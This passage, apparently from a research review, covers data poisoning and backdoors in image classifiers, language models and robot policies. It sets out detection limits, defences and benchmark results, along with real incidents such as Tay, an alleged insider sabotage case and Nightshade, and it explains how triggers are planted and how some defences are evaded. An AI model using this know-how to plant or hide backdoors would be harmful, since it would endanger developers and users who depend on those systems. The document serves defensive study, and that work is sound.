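Spectral signatures depend on the assumption that poisoned images have unusual features for their class. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that every detector needs some assumption of this kind, because without one a backdoor trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data.

Suppose, for example, that a collection has 5,000 pictures labelled "boat", and 250 of them include an orange lifebuoy. The boats in that harbour may really carry lifebuoys, or an attacker may have added those 250 pictures so that the model would call anything with a lifebuoy a boat. The files could be exactly the same in both cases, so a program that sees only the files has to give the same answer in both and will be wrong in one of them.

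Khaddaj and colleagues explicitly assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is strong, roughly, if adding one more training image that has it greatly changes the model's output on other images that have it. Their detector searches for the group of images that share the strongest feature. An attacker could defeat it with a trigger that is weaker than some natural feature.

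The argument rules out a detector that works on every dataset, but a developer usually knows something about the data. If no boat in the harbour carries an orange lifebuoy, 250 pictures of boats with one are suspicious. A model that labels everything with a lifebuoy as a boat is also faulty even if nobody attacked it, so the developer may want to fix it without first determining whether the data was poisoned.

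Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, proves a limit on another kind of test. This test measures how sharply the model's loss curves when the input changes, because a backdoor can make the model unusually sensitive to the pixels of the trigger. Granziol uses a simplified mathematical model of very wide networks, in which the extra curvature from a group of mislabelled poisoned examples is

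$$\Lambda = \frac{r^2}{\ell^4}\,(\Delta f)^2$$

Here $\Delta f$ is how far the poison moves the model's output, $r$ is the distance between the triggered input and the poisoned examples, and $\ell$ is the distance over which the model treats inputs as similar. If $\ell$ and $\Delta f$ are both 1, the curvature is 1 when $r$ is 1 but only 0.01 when $r$ is 0.1, although the attack works equally well in both cases. The attack can therefore succeed with too little curvature to notice when the poisoned examples are nearly copies of the triggered input.

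Granziol's experiments with deep networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 support this, since attacks began to succeed at poisoning rates too low for the curvature to reveal the trigger. The proof doesn't apply directly to Tran and colleagues' method, which measures variation between features. But Granziol also found that training moved the features of triggered images towards the average of the attacker's chosen class. A strong enough shift would shrink the gap that spectral signatures need.

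### Limiting what a few examples can do

Another approach, Deep Partition Aggregation, limits the effect of poison without trying to find it. Levine and Feizi proposed it in 2020. The developer splits the training data into many groups, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a group using only the example's own content, so adding or removing one example changes only one group, and so at most one model.

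Suppose 250 models classify a photograph. 181 vote for "stop sign", 50 for "speed limit", and the other 19 for various other signs. In the worst case, each inserted or deleted training example turns one vote for "stop sign" into a vote for "speed limit", which narrows the gap by two. After 65 changes, "stop sign" still wins by 116 votes to 115. After 66, it could lose. The guaranteed number is

$$\left\lfloor\frac{181-50}{2}\right\rfloor = 65$$

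This holds for any 65 insertions or deletions, however the attacker designs them. Altering an existing image counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the new version may land in a different group, so the guarantee covers only 32 alterations. It also applies only to this photograph. A photograph with a vote of 130 to 110 would be safe against only ten insertions. The guarantee covers backdoors too, because the photograph can include a trigger, but it ensures only that the result is the same as the models would have given without the poison.

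The main drawback is lower accuracy. If a developer split CIFAR-10 into 250 groups, each model would train on about 200 images (20 per class) instead of 50,000. The vote corrects some of the models' errors, but not those that most of them share. Training needn't take much longer in total, since each model processes only a small part of the data, but storing 250 models and running all of them on every new picture would be a serious burden for a car or a robot arm.

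An attacker can defeat the vote by supplying more poisoned examples than the guarantee covers. The CLIP backdoor used 300 poisoned pairs, and gradient matching on ImageNet used about 640 images, both well over the guarantee's limit of 65. The guarantee also fails if all 250 models start from the same downloaded network and that network has a backdoor.

Applying this to robots would be difficult. A dataset of 50 demonstrations can't be usefully split into 250 groups, and robot actions are numbers rather than classes. An untested alternative is to train nine models on separate groups of demonstrations and use the median command for each joint. Three poisoned demonstrations could corrupt at most three models, and the median would stay within the range of the other six. But if some models steer left around an obstacle and others steer right, the median could steer straight into it.

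Granziol proposes a change to training that takes less computation, which is to penalise the model when small changes to the input have a large effect on the loss. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger. In the experiments, the penalty made attacks less successful, especially when training also included random crops and flips. A stronger penalty always lowered accuracy on ordinary images, though, and longer training recovered some of that accuracy but also made the poison more effective.

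### Testing and repairing a finished model

Someone who downloads a model may never see its training data. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model alone. For each class $t$, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model put any clean image in that class:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_{x}\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\,t\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

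The mask $m$ sets which pixels of image $x$ to replace, $\Delta$ holds the replacement pixels, $f$ is the model, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large mask. It takes a large patch to make a normal model label every picture a cat, but if the model has a backdoor for that label, a patch about the size of the trigger may be enough. If most classes need around 100 pixels and one needs nine, that class is suspicious, and its reconstructed patch shows roughly what the trigger looks like.

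The defender needs the model's weights, some clean images and time for one search per class, which means 1,000 searches for ImageNet. The method assumes the trigger is small and the same on every picture. A trigger that covers the whole image faintly doesn't produce an unusually small patch. Poison aimed at a single photograph, such as feature collision, has no trigger to reconstruct. Robot models have no list of classes to search, since their output can be any of countless movements.

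Fine-Pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published in 2018, is a method for repairing a backdoored model. In BadNets, some neurons responded only to the trigger. The defender runs clean images through the model, removes the neurons that stay inactive, and trains the model a little more on clean data. This requires trustworthy data for the same task. An attacker who controls training can defeat the pruning by making the backdoor rely on neurons that the model also needs for ordinary images.

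Many developers already fine-tune on clean data, but evidence that this removes backdoors is mixed. It nearly eliminated a backdoor in one of Souly and colleagues' language models but only weakened Huang and colleagues' robot attack. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried three different amounts of clean data on a real arm that drops a screw when it sees the trigger. With each amount, the arm still carried out the attack in three or four of five attempts and never completed its task with the trigger in view. Five attempts are too few to estimate the attack's success rate precisely, but they do show that fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove backdoors.

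### How well published defences hold up

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, November 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences. Of these, 181 came from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025, and the other two cover popular older methods, one of them Fine-Pruning. Nearly 60% of the defences act after training and 33% during it, while fewer than 5% act only before it or combine stages.

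Most of the papers tested their defences under easy conditions. Over 73% used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used ImageNet. The attacks were mostly old ones with visible triggers and wrong labels. Only about 5% of the papers reported how long the defence took to run. The review found that 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence, so its introduction overstates the problem by saying that researchers almost never test against one.

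Abad and colleagues then re-ran a selection of defences, 16 according to the abstract and 15 according to the main text. They used five attacks, four types of network and three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

The table shows some of the CIFAR-100 results, averaged over attacks and networks. The attack success rates are for a 1% poisoning rate.

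| Defence | When it acts | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, 1% poison | Clean accuracy, no poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | Before training | 22.7% | 12.3% | 12.6% |
| Spectral signatures | Before the final training run | 63.5% | 57.9% | 69.1% |
| Trap and Replace | During training | 18.1% | 55.2% | 55.3% |
| PDB | During training | 36.7% | 64.8% | 71.6% |
| NAD | After training | 33.2% | 64.5% | 68.3% |
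| AIBD | After training | 0.1% | 2.9% | 3.6% |

AIBD stopped nearly every attack, but it also made the model useless, even when there was no poison. NAD and PDB kept accuracy reasonably high, but about a third of the attacks still succeeded. On the handwritten digits, the same two defences had cut attack success to roughly 10–18% with at least 92% accuracy, so testing them only on digits would have made them look much better.

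On ImageNet, only Metasift worked, reducing attack success to 1% or less while keeping accuracy at about 66–80%. The other defences left the backdoor in place, left the model unusable or didn't finish running. But Metasift was nearly useless on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was about 12%, so a defence that works on a large dataset may fail on a smaller one.

Clean-label poison was especially difficult to defend against. On CIFAR-100, the defences that best suppressed a clean-label attack called Narcissus did so by cutting the model's accuracy below 10%. Abad and colleagues also poisoned ten models to test Neural Cleanse and two other detectors. The detectors found successful BadNets attacks across different networks, but missed successful Narcissus attacks.

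Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings on every dataset, and they acknowledge that these results probably understate how well several of the defences work. The test is still a fair measure of what a developer would get from downloading the code, since a developer who doesn't know the attack can't tune a defence against it.

The result for spectral signatures may have another explanation. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. If an attacker poisons 5% of the dataset and gives every poisoned image the same label, that class has 2,500 poisoned images and about 500 clean ones, but the method assumes that most images in a class are clean. This fits the results, where attack success with this defence rose from 41.4% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% to 95.3% at 20%.

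### Defences for robot models

Robot controllers already have safety software that rejects movements beyond the arm's limits on position, speed or force. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the software doesn't stop a robot from dropping a part or putting it in the wrong box, because those movements stay within the limits.

Generic defences have also done badly. *AttackVLA* tested several against its own object-and-phrase backdoor. Adding random noise to the images left the attack with an average success rate of 75.6%, as did scrambling parts of the instruction. Asking a language model to spot suspicious instructions lowered the rate only to 54.7%.

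The most thoroughly tested robot defence is TrustVLA. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined models with two backdoors, BadVLA and INFUSE. INFUSE alters parts of the model that later fine-tuning barely changes. On clean images, the models' internal uncertainty varied across the picture. With a trigger in view, this uncertainty became almost uniform, and the later layers gave more weight to the area around the trigger.

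TrustVLA uses these signs while the robot is running. The user first records a small set of clean episodes to establish a normal range for an anomaly score. When an image's score exceeds that range, the software picks out small regions that gain attention in the model's later layers and covers each in turn. If covering a region brings the score back to normal, the software fills that region in from its surroundings and gives the repaired image to the robot. If no region does, it reports a fault instead of using the image.

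The table shows how much of the robot's normal success was lost when the trigger appeared, averaged over the four sets of LIBERO tasks.

| Defence | BadVLA | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Image compression | 100% | 100% |
| Random noise | 100% | 100% |
| Resetting suspicious weights | 99.9% | 60.1% |
| TrustVLA | 7.0% | 2.2% |

There were no false alarms in 2,000 clean episodes for either attack. Fu and colleagues also report that Fine-Pruning badly damaged the models' normal performance. On a real robot arm controlled by a model with a BadVLA backdoor, the trigger cut success to 1 of 30 attempts in each of two tasks. TrustVLA raised it to 15 and 24 of 30, compared with 17 and 28 for the same model without a trigger. Even without the trigger, the poisoned model was noticeably worse than a clean one at the first task (17 successes against 26), so ordinary testing might have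 exposed that attack.

These are good results, but both attacks require control over training or the model itself. Fu and colleagues did not test TrustVLA on attacks that an outside data contributor could carry out, such as GoBA. The defence also needs access to the model's internal calculations, so it won't work with a model running on somebody else's server. It can't repair an instruction containing "!Imperio" or an unusual starting arm position, because there is no patch in the image to remove. If the trigger is an open drawer or an upside-down cup that the robot needs for its task, removing it from the image could also cause a failure.

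*When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related defence. It compares each part of the image with features from the robot's own successful episodes, selects only the unusual parts that also attract strong attention, and has a separate network redraw them. Li and colleagues report that this greatly reduced attack success on several robots and preserved normal performance. They sort the attention values into six groups because their arm has six joints, but the number of joints isn't obviously related to the number of distinct regions in an image. Three people worked on both this defence and TrustVLA, so the two papers aren't fully independent evidence.

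Zhang and colleagues ran a more independent test on two industrial arms. They edited five demonstrations, 10% of the data, so that the arm would drop an object when a common workshop item was in view. The attack succeeded in 36 of 40 attempts. Without the trigger, the arms did their normal tasks in 37 of 40. This is much stronger evidence than DropVLA's 20% that poisoned data can make a real arm drop something on cue, though DropVLA used a lower poisoning rate (4%).

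Zhang and colleagues' defence marks the parts of the image that matter for the task, then looks for suspicious regions elsewhere and cleans them. With the trigger present, the arm completed its task in all five attempts, yet the paper also counts one of the five attacks as successful, perhaps because the arm dropped the screw and picked it up again. On a small onboard computer, the arm completed 29 cycles in ten minutes with the defence and 32 without it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who put the trigger on the object being handled would get around the defence.

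Detectors that examine a robot's actions have given inconsistent results. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, one detector caught 96–98% of attacks with a simple trigger but only 1–18% of attacks using two more selective designs, although another test flagged both designs.

### Checking robot recordings

All these robot defences act on a finished model. A developer could also check the recordings before training, and robot data is well suited to this because its parts have to be consistent with one another. If a command moves a joint to 40°, the joint sensor should soon read about 40° and the cameras should show the arm moving. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a detector needs extra knowledge of this kind.

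The poisoned episodes in Bühler and Schutera's Lego experiment would fail several such checks because they contain one still image and one fixed action throughout. Software could flag the frozen image by subtracting each frame from the next, and the constant action by measuring how much the commands vary. It could also detect that the arm never reached the supposedly commanded position.

The table applies four possible checks to published attacks. The entries are inferred from how each attack edits the data, because none of the robot studies described here tested these checks.

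| Check | Attacks it would probably catch | Attacks that would probably pass |
|---|---|---|
| Do the camera images change? | Lego experiment | Any attack that keeps the original video |
| Do the commands vary? | Lego experiment | State Backdoor, DropVLA, SilentDrift, GoBA |
| Do the joint readings follow the commands? | Lego experiment, State Backdoor with reversed actions | GoBA, the early part of SilentDrift |
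| Does the motion match the instruction? | GoBA | SilentDrift, DropVLA |

The joint check would catch reversed actions only if the attacker left the original sensor readings in place. It might also catch DropVLA's false command to open the gripper, but the command lasts only eight steps, so a check that allows for a real gripper's normal delay could miss it.

GoBA passes the first three checks because a person really steered the arm through the attacker's task. To catch it, a reviewer or a vision-language model would have to notice that the robot moves a box when the instruction is about soup. This check would work poorly on community datasets with vague or missing instructions. An attacker can also leave the motion correct. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) studies clean-label poisoning of behaviour cloning with visual triggers. Checks on the motion would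 presumably miss such episodes, but a check for unusual patches in the images might catch them.

These checks would mainly make an attack harder, because the attacker would need an arm or a good simulator to record consistent false episodes instead of editing existing files. They would also produce false alarms, since a real arm sometimes waits and a real camera sometimes freezes.

For robot data, though, people could review the false alarms by hand. If the checks wrongly flagged 1% of the 22,900 community episodes, reviewers would have to watch about 229 clean episodes, which is less than an hour of video at 15 seconds each. The same false-alarm rate on Re-LAION-5B would flag 55 million pictures.

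## Recorded cases of poisoned training data

In the attacks described so far, researchers poisoned the data themselves and usually trained the model too. A clear case outside the laboratory would need evidence that someone deliberately altered training data, that a model was trained on it, and that this changed the model's behaviour. Several real incidents have one or two of these elements. Only one seems to have all three, and the only evidence for it is a single anonymous survey reply.

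### Tay and other public cases

The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft took it offline within a day because users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by a US non-profit, lists this as poisoning because, it says, Tay used its conversations as training data. But Tay also had a "repeat after me" command, which could produce offensive messages without any training on them. Some of the offensive messages weren't repetitions, which fits poisoning better. Microsoft's public explanation didn't describe how Tay learned, so it is hard to tell how much of the behaviour came from training.

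In another ATLAS case, somebody uploaded many altered copies of one ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service through which security companies share suspicious files. Most of the copies didn't run, yet several companies' products began to label them as that ransomware. The ATLAS entry presents this as evidence that the copies had poisoned the products' training data. That is possible, but an unpoisoned classifier might also have flagged files so similar to the original. In a third entry, the PoisonGPT demonstration, researchers edited a language model's weights directly rather than poisoning its training data.

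Claims that online text has corrupted language models are hard to check because many chatbots also search the web. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a Russian propaganda network about a third of the time. But most of those chatbots cited the network's articles, which suggests that they found the articles while answering. To show that training was responsible, a researcher would have to turn off web search and compare models trained before and after the articles appeared.

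Poison Fountain, an anonymous campaign that became public in January 2026, asks website owners to feed corrupted material to AI companies' crawlers. The campaign is good evidence that some people want to poison models, but it doesn't show that any developer trained on the material or that a model got worse.

### Sabotage by insiders

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, alleges that an intern sabotaged the training of one of its models in June and July 2024. According to the company's account in TechNode (2024), he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources and tampered with the code of a research project, but official projects were unaffected. ByteDance dismissed him in August and later sued him for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. Insurance Journal (2024) notes that suing an intern, and for such a large sum, is unusual in China. ByteDance's allegations are not court findings.

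The alleged tampering was with code, so this wasn't data poisoning. It is still relevant because someone who can change the training code can often change the data too, and a grievance is a more ordinary motive than those considered in most research papers.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning and asked whether anyone had ever got around their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five of them described an attack on the machine learning itself, and two of those attacks were poisoning. One of the two replies vaguely mentioned systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". The other said that a partner firm's employees, who labelled training data, "feel threatened by automation, and either stall or sabotage the labeling effort", and that this harmed the models.

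Only this reply seems to have all three elements of a clear case, but it omits what the data was, how anyone discovered the sabotage and how badly it harmed the models. The reply makes one common research assumption look more realistic, since someone in this position could carry out the lane-detection attack of Han and colleagues.

Two replies out of 139 is 1.4%, but this isn't an estimate of how common poisoning is. Grosse and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts and online communities, and the answers are unverified recollections. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. Nine more participants reported an incident in too little detail to classify, so the count may also leave out some cases of poisoning.

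Even insiders can find it difficult to tell an attack from an accident. One participant described "something kind of like a poisoning attack", in which a single family of malware was so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one. The cause was a badly configured filter. Two others reported that image recognition errors had led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths. Grosse and colleagues classed these cases as evasion, and both participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

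### Nightshade

The largest known effort to poison image models is a public one by artists. They use Nightshade, a free program by Ben Zhao, Heather Zheng and their colleagues at the University of Chicago, to change their pictures slightly before posting them online. The changes are meant to make image generators learn the wrong thing when developers use the pictures without permission.

The method is close to feature collision. To poison a picture of a cow, the program picks a picture of something unrelated, such as a car, and looks for a small change $\delta$ to the cow picture that solves

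$$\min_{\delta}\; D\big(F(x_{\text{cow}}+\delta),\; F(x_{\text{car}})\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta|<p$$

Here $F$ turns a picture into features like those a generator uses, $D$ is the distance between two sets of features, and $p$ limits how visible the change can be. A person still sees a cow, and the caption "cow" is correct. A generator that trains on the pair learns to connect the word "cow" with the features of a car, and after enough such pairs it starts to draw cars when a user asks for cows.

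In a University of Chicago (2024) interview, Zhao said that 100 or 200 treated pictures can be enough, even though the models train on hundreds of millions. Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI 'Poison' into Their Art. Here's How It Works* gives a similar figure of a few hundred. The number can be this low because the effect of the treated pictures depends mainly on how many clean pictures show the same thing, so rare subjects should be easier to poison than common ones. Suppose a developer updates a generator with a million pictures, of which 400 show cows. If artists add 200 treated pictures of cows, these make up only 0.02% of all the pictures but a third of the cow pictures. If the update had 20,000 clean cow pictures, the same 200 would make up about 1% of the cow pictures and would probably have much less effect.

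Nightshade has spread widely, though it is unclear how widely. According to Zhao, hundreds of thousands of people had downloaded it by the time of the *Scientific American* article. In 2025, the University of Cambridge put the combined downloads of Nightshade and Glaze, a related program from the same lab, at almost nine million. That figure overstates the amount of poisoning because Glaze is meant to hide an artist's style, not to corrupt what a model learns about objects such as cows. Downloads also don't show how many treated pictures people have posted. One artist told *Scientific American* that treating a single picture can take hours. At two hours each, 200 pictures would take one computer more than two weeks.

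The same article says that the tools can't protect pictures that are already in a training set. Zhao partly disagrees, arguing that developers constantly need new data, so an artist can replace an old picture on their website with a treated one and wait for a crawler to collect it. If the dataset is a list of links, such as LAION-5B, this would be split-view poisoning by the website's rightful owner. A hash check would reject the treated picture, just as it would reject one substituted by anyone else.

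Other researchers have found ways to remove the poison. Researchers at the University of Cambridge, with colleagues in Darmstadt and San Antonio, developed LightShed, a program that detects whether a picture has been treated, reconstructs the added pattern using what it has learned from publicly available poisoned examples, and removes it. The university reports that LightShed detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy. If that is the share of treated pictures it catches, about 20 in 100,000 would get through, fewer than the 100 or more that Zhao estimates it takes to corrupt a single subject.

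Developers may not even need a specialised program to remove protective patterns. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image generators with instructions such as "Denoise this image". The open models they used compress a picture, add noise and rebuild it, which can remove the protective pattern while keeping what a person sees. The method worked against six kinds of protection, including Mist, which guards an artist's style. Nightshade wasn't among the six, so the result shows only that similar patterns are fragile. Pleimling and colleagues also found that larger, more advanced generators removed the patterns better. This puts artists at a lasting disadvantage, because a developer can try each new tool on a copied picture after the artist can no longer strengthen its protection.

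Zheng said in the interview that Nightshade's aim is to make using unlicensed pictures more expensive than paying for them. Nightshade could still serve that aim if developers clean the pictures successfully, because scanning billions of pictures costs money. But if one automatic program can both find and repair the treated pictures, the extra cost per picture may be small, and the developer can still train on the artist's work.

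Nobody seems to have published a measurement of Nightshade's effect on a commercial image generator. So many people use the program that developers have probably collected some of the altered pictures, but they rarely disclose their training data or filters, and a generator can draw a subject wrongly for many other reasons. A useful test would compare successive versions of a generator on subjects that artists have often treated with Nightshade and on similar subjects that they have left alone. Without such a test, Nightshade is a well-documented attempt to poison image models, but it is unknown whether it has worked outside the laboratory.

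### A search for poisoned domains

Carlini and colleagues looked for attackers who had already bought expired domains linked in image datasets. They searched for domains that had both changed owner and served different pictures since the datasets were released.

The researchers first checked Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they had the original pictures. Among the domains hosting more than ten images, the only one that matched belonged to a speculator and returned an advertisement in place of every picture. A stricter comparison, which flagged any change to a file, found two more domains that appeared to have new owners. Their registrations had lapsed for a time, but the owners were the same and had only saved the pictures in a different format.

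LAION-400M was much harder to check. The original pictures no longer existed, so Carlini and colleagues compared the originals' CLIP features with those of pictures downloaded in April and August 2022. By August, 183 million pictures had changed, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one of them. The researchers examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed pictures, and found nothing malicious.

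This is good evidence against a large attack on either dataset before the method became public, because such an attack would probably have involved one of those 700 domains. It is weaker evidence against small attacks. Even if the researchers had examined 3,000 domains at random and found no attack, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, or 4,200 of the domains with changed pictures. The search also couldn't find website owners who poisoned their own pictures, since their domains would not have changed hands. It ended in August 2022, so it can't show whether anyone copied the idea after Carlini and colleagues published it.

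### What the lack of cases can show

One explanation for the shortage of recorded cases is that few people have much to gain from poisoning data. Criminals already buy expired domains to spread malware, steal data or show advertisements, as Carlini and colleagues point out, so they have the skills and money to poison a dataset. But an advertisement earns money immediately, while an attacker who poisons a dataset gains only if a developer downloads the data, trains on it and releases a model that the attacker can exploit. Eight participants in the survey by Grosse and colleagues cited doubts about the attacker as a reason poisoning was irrelevant to their work.

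But some attacks would have an obvious use. In a simulation, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. A safety filter then classed a picture of their choice as unsuitable for work more than 90% of the time. If the developer of a real filter trained on the poisoned data, an attacker could get a rival's pictures blocked.

Attacks may also go unnoticed, especially if they plant a backdoor. When a model does fail, its developer has to trace the failure to a few files among millions and then show that someone altered them deliberately. The vehicle replies in the survey show how easily an investigation can stop before that point.

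Companies that find poisoned data have little reason to announce it, since they can delete it and train again. The alleged tampering at ByteDance took place in June and July, but Fortune (2024) did not report the company's confirmation until October, after posts about the incident had spread on Chinese social media. Nightshade is an exception because its makers want developers to know about it. The public record therefore probably overrepresents poisoning that people announce.

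The lack of known cases is strong evidence against frequent, obvious sabotage of public models, but weak evidence against a few hidden backdoors, because hidden attacks are less likely to become public. If 20 serious attacks had taken place and each had a 5% chance of becoming known, there would be a 36% chance that nobody had heard of any of them. If each had a 50% chance, that probability would be about one in a million. The lack of known cases is also not evidence for hidden backdoors, since there would be none to report if no backdoors existed.

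There is even less evidence about robots and vehicles. None of the incidents described here is a confirmed poisoning of either, but Carlini and colleagues checked only image datasets, and Grosse and colleagues asked about AI systems in general. Robot models trained on volunteers' recordings are also recent; SmolVLA dates from 2025. Attackers have had little time to poison such data and few working robots to target, so even a thorough search that found nothing would be weak evidence of what will happen once these robots are common.

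## What researchers and practitioners say about the risk

Few cases of data poisoning have been recorded, so opinions about the risk rest mostly on laboratory results and guesses about what attackers want. Opinions also depend on whether people are asked if poisoning deserves research, if it is practical, or if it should take priority over other threats. A security engineer might think that poisoning is worth studying and that a determined attacker could manage it, but still spend the year's budget on protecting passwords. Surveys usually measure only one of these three judgements.

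### Surveys of practitioners

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed a developer and someone responsible for security at each of 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning*. They asked which of 11 listed attacks on machine learning would affect the organisation most. Ten organisations chose poisoning, six chose model stealing (copying a model by querying it repeatedly), and four chose backdoored models, which were listed separately. The published counts add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations had one vote, so one of the figures must be slightly wrong.

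The question was about harm, so an organisation could choose poisoning and still think it unlikely. Most were choosing from a list they had just heard explained, since only five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the fame of Microsoft's chatbot Tay may have influenced the answers, and one financial technology company mentioned Tay when it described its worries.

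All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to defend against attacks on machine learning. Those six were talking about such attacks in general, so the number ready to assign staff to poisoning may be lower. One security analyst named phishing and malware as the main threats and said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

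The sample is a poor guide to views on vehicles and robots. Of the 28 organisations, 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government. None of the 28 chose attacks with physical objects, and Kumar and colleagues suggest this may be partly because they had no physical products such as cars or drones. In their article on defences, Cinà and colleagues nevertheless cite the interviews as showing that companies working with machine learning fear poisoning more than any other threat. Ten votes from a small and unusually security-minded group are weak evidence for such a general claim.

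The report of sabotaged labels came from a survey of 139 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues. They began with an open question about the most pressing security challenges in the participants' work with AI, before any attack had come up. Poisoning appeared seven times in the answers, evasion three times and model stealing once. Ordinary security problems, such as access control, appeared 35 times, and general worries about data, such as leaks, 52 times.

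The participants then read short descriptions of five real attacks, which were not named, and rated how relevant each one was to their own work. A sixth attack was made up to check whether people were reading carefully. The table shows the average ratings, with separate averages for the 40 participants who reported knowledge of attacks on machine learning.

| Attack | Everyone (139) | Knew about such attacks (40) | Did not (99) |
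|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning that harms performance | 2.37 | 2.88 | 2.17 |
| Evasion | 1.99 | 2.65 | 1.73 |
| Backdoor | 1.76 | 2.38 | 1.51 |
| Finding out whether an example was in the training data | 1.71 | 2.40 | 1.42 |
| Model stealing | 1.71 | 2.35 | 1.44 |
| Made-up attack | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.15 |

The researchers also assigned numbers to missing ratings, so the averages don't correspond to points on the scale, which ran from "irrelevant" to "very relevant". The ranking is more informative, but everyone saw the poisoning question first, and Grosse and colleagues suspect that people may have been tired by the later questions. Tiredness can't explain everything, since the made-up attack was the fourth one shown and scored far lower than the two real attacks shown after it.

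Participants rated poisoning that makes a model worse overall above backdoors, although researchers generally pay more attention to backdoors. The reason may be that a drop in performance resembles problems practitioners already have. A backdoor also requires an attacker with a specific plan, and many participants doubted that they faced such an attacker.

In their written explanations, 69 participants gave reasons why poisoning was relevant and 51 gave reasons why it wasn't. The most common specific reason for concern, given by ten people, was that it mattered in their particular application, such as using AI to detect attacks. Nine mentioned the effect on performance, and five thought an attacker was credible, for instance because many users contributed data. Among those who gave reasons against, 14 said outsiders couldn't access their training data, nine said the threat didn't fit their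 use of AI, and five relied on people who checked the data. One participant's data came from clinical studies that the company ran itself.

A robotics company that records all its own demonstrations could give the same answer, but a developer who trains on volunteers' uploads couldn't. The ratings therefore average over organisations with very different exposure to poisoning, and a respondent who gives a low rating may be correctly describing their own company's data rather than judging the risk in general.

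As the table shows, participants who knew more about the attacks were also more concerned about them. People who understand the attacks may see dangers that others miss, or people who already worry about attacks may be more likely to study them. Grosse and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The 15 participants from IT security companies also rated backdoors much higher (3.0) than everyone else did (1.6). They may be better informed, but their work also gives them more reason to think about attackers.

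### Surveys since 2025

The recent surveys are much smaller. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Eight with experience of neural networks chose the attack that best described what someone could do to such a network. Five chose poisoning the training data with a large amount of malicious material, two chose manipulated inputs, and one chose reverse engineering. The question was about what is possible, so the answers don't show whether any of the five considered poisoning urgent.

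Participants with an education in security were more concerned about attacks, while an education in machine learning had no clear effect. That agrees with the larger survey, though 12 people are too few to confirm much. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people in industry on a wider range of subjects. One participant said companies need to protect against data poisoning and malware hidden in data.

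There seems to be no published survey of roboticists about data poisoning. The survey of 139 people did not list robotics as an industry, and only 5.7% of participants, about eight people, worked in computer vision. All the larger surveys predate the recent growth in shared robot recordings. Someone who said in 2022 that outsiders couldn't tamper with the training data may now be fine-tuning a model trained on strangers' uploads.

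### How research assumptions compare with practice

A larger study by some of the same researchers, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), asked 271 people who work directly with AI about their working conditions rather than their fears. It compared their answers with the assumptions in published attacks. Of those surveyed, 71.6% said outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said the data was public. An attacker needs access to both the training data and the finished model's input for a backdoor, and only 4.7% gave outsiders both.

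Even a closed dataset can contain web data, so these figures understate the exposure. Among participants whose training data was inaccessible, 47.1% used no public data, but 10% got more than three quarters of their data from public sources. The researchers therefore compared the share of data that practitioners take from public sources with the share altered by attacks in published vision papers.

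| Share of training data | Papers on general poisoning that alter this share | Papers on backdoors that alter this share | Practitioners who get this share from public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | under 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 3 | 0 | under 30.3% |

The last column doesn't add up to 100% because two of its figures are upper limits and about a fifth of participants didn't answer. Two thirds of the papers assumed that the attacker could alter 10–30% of the data, which was the least common situation in practice. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker. But for each of the six attacks they studied, they found participants it could apply to, so they don't dismiss any of them as imaginary.

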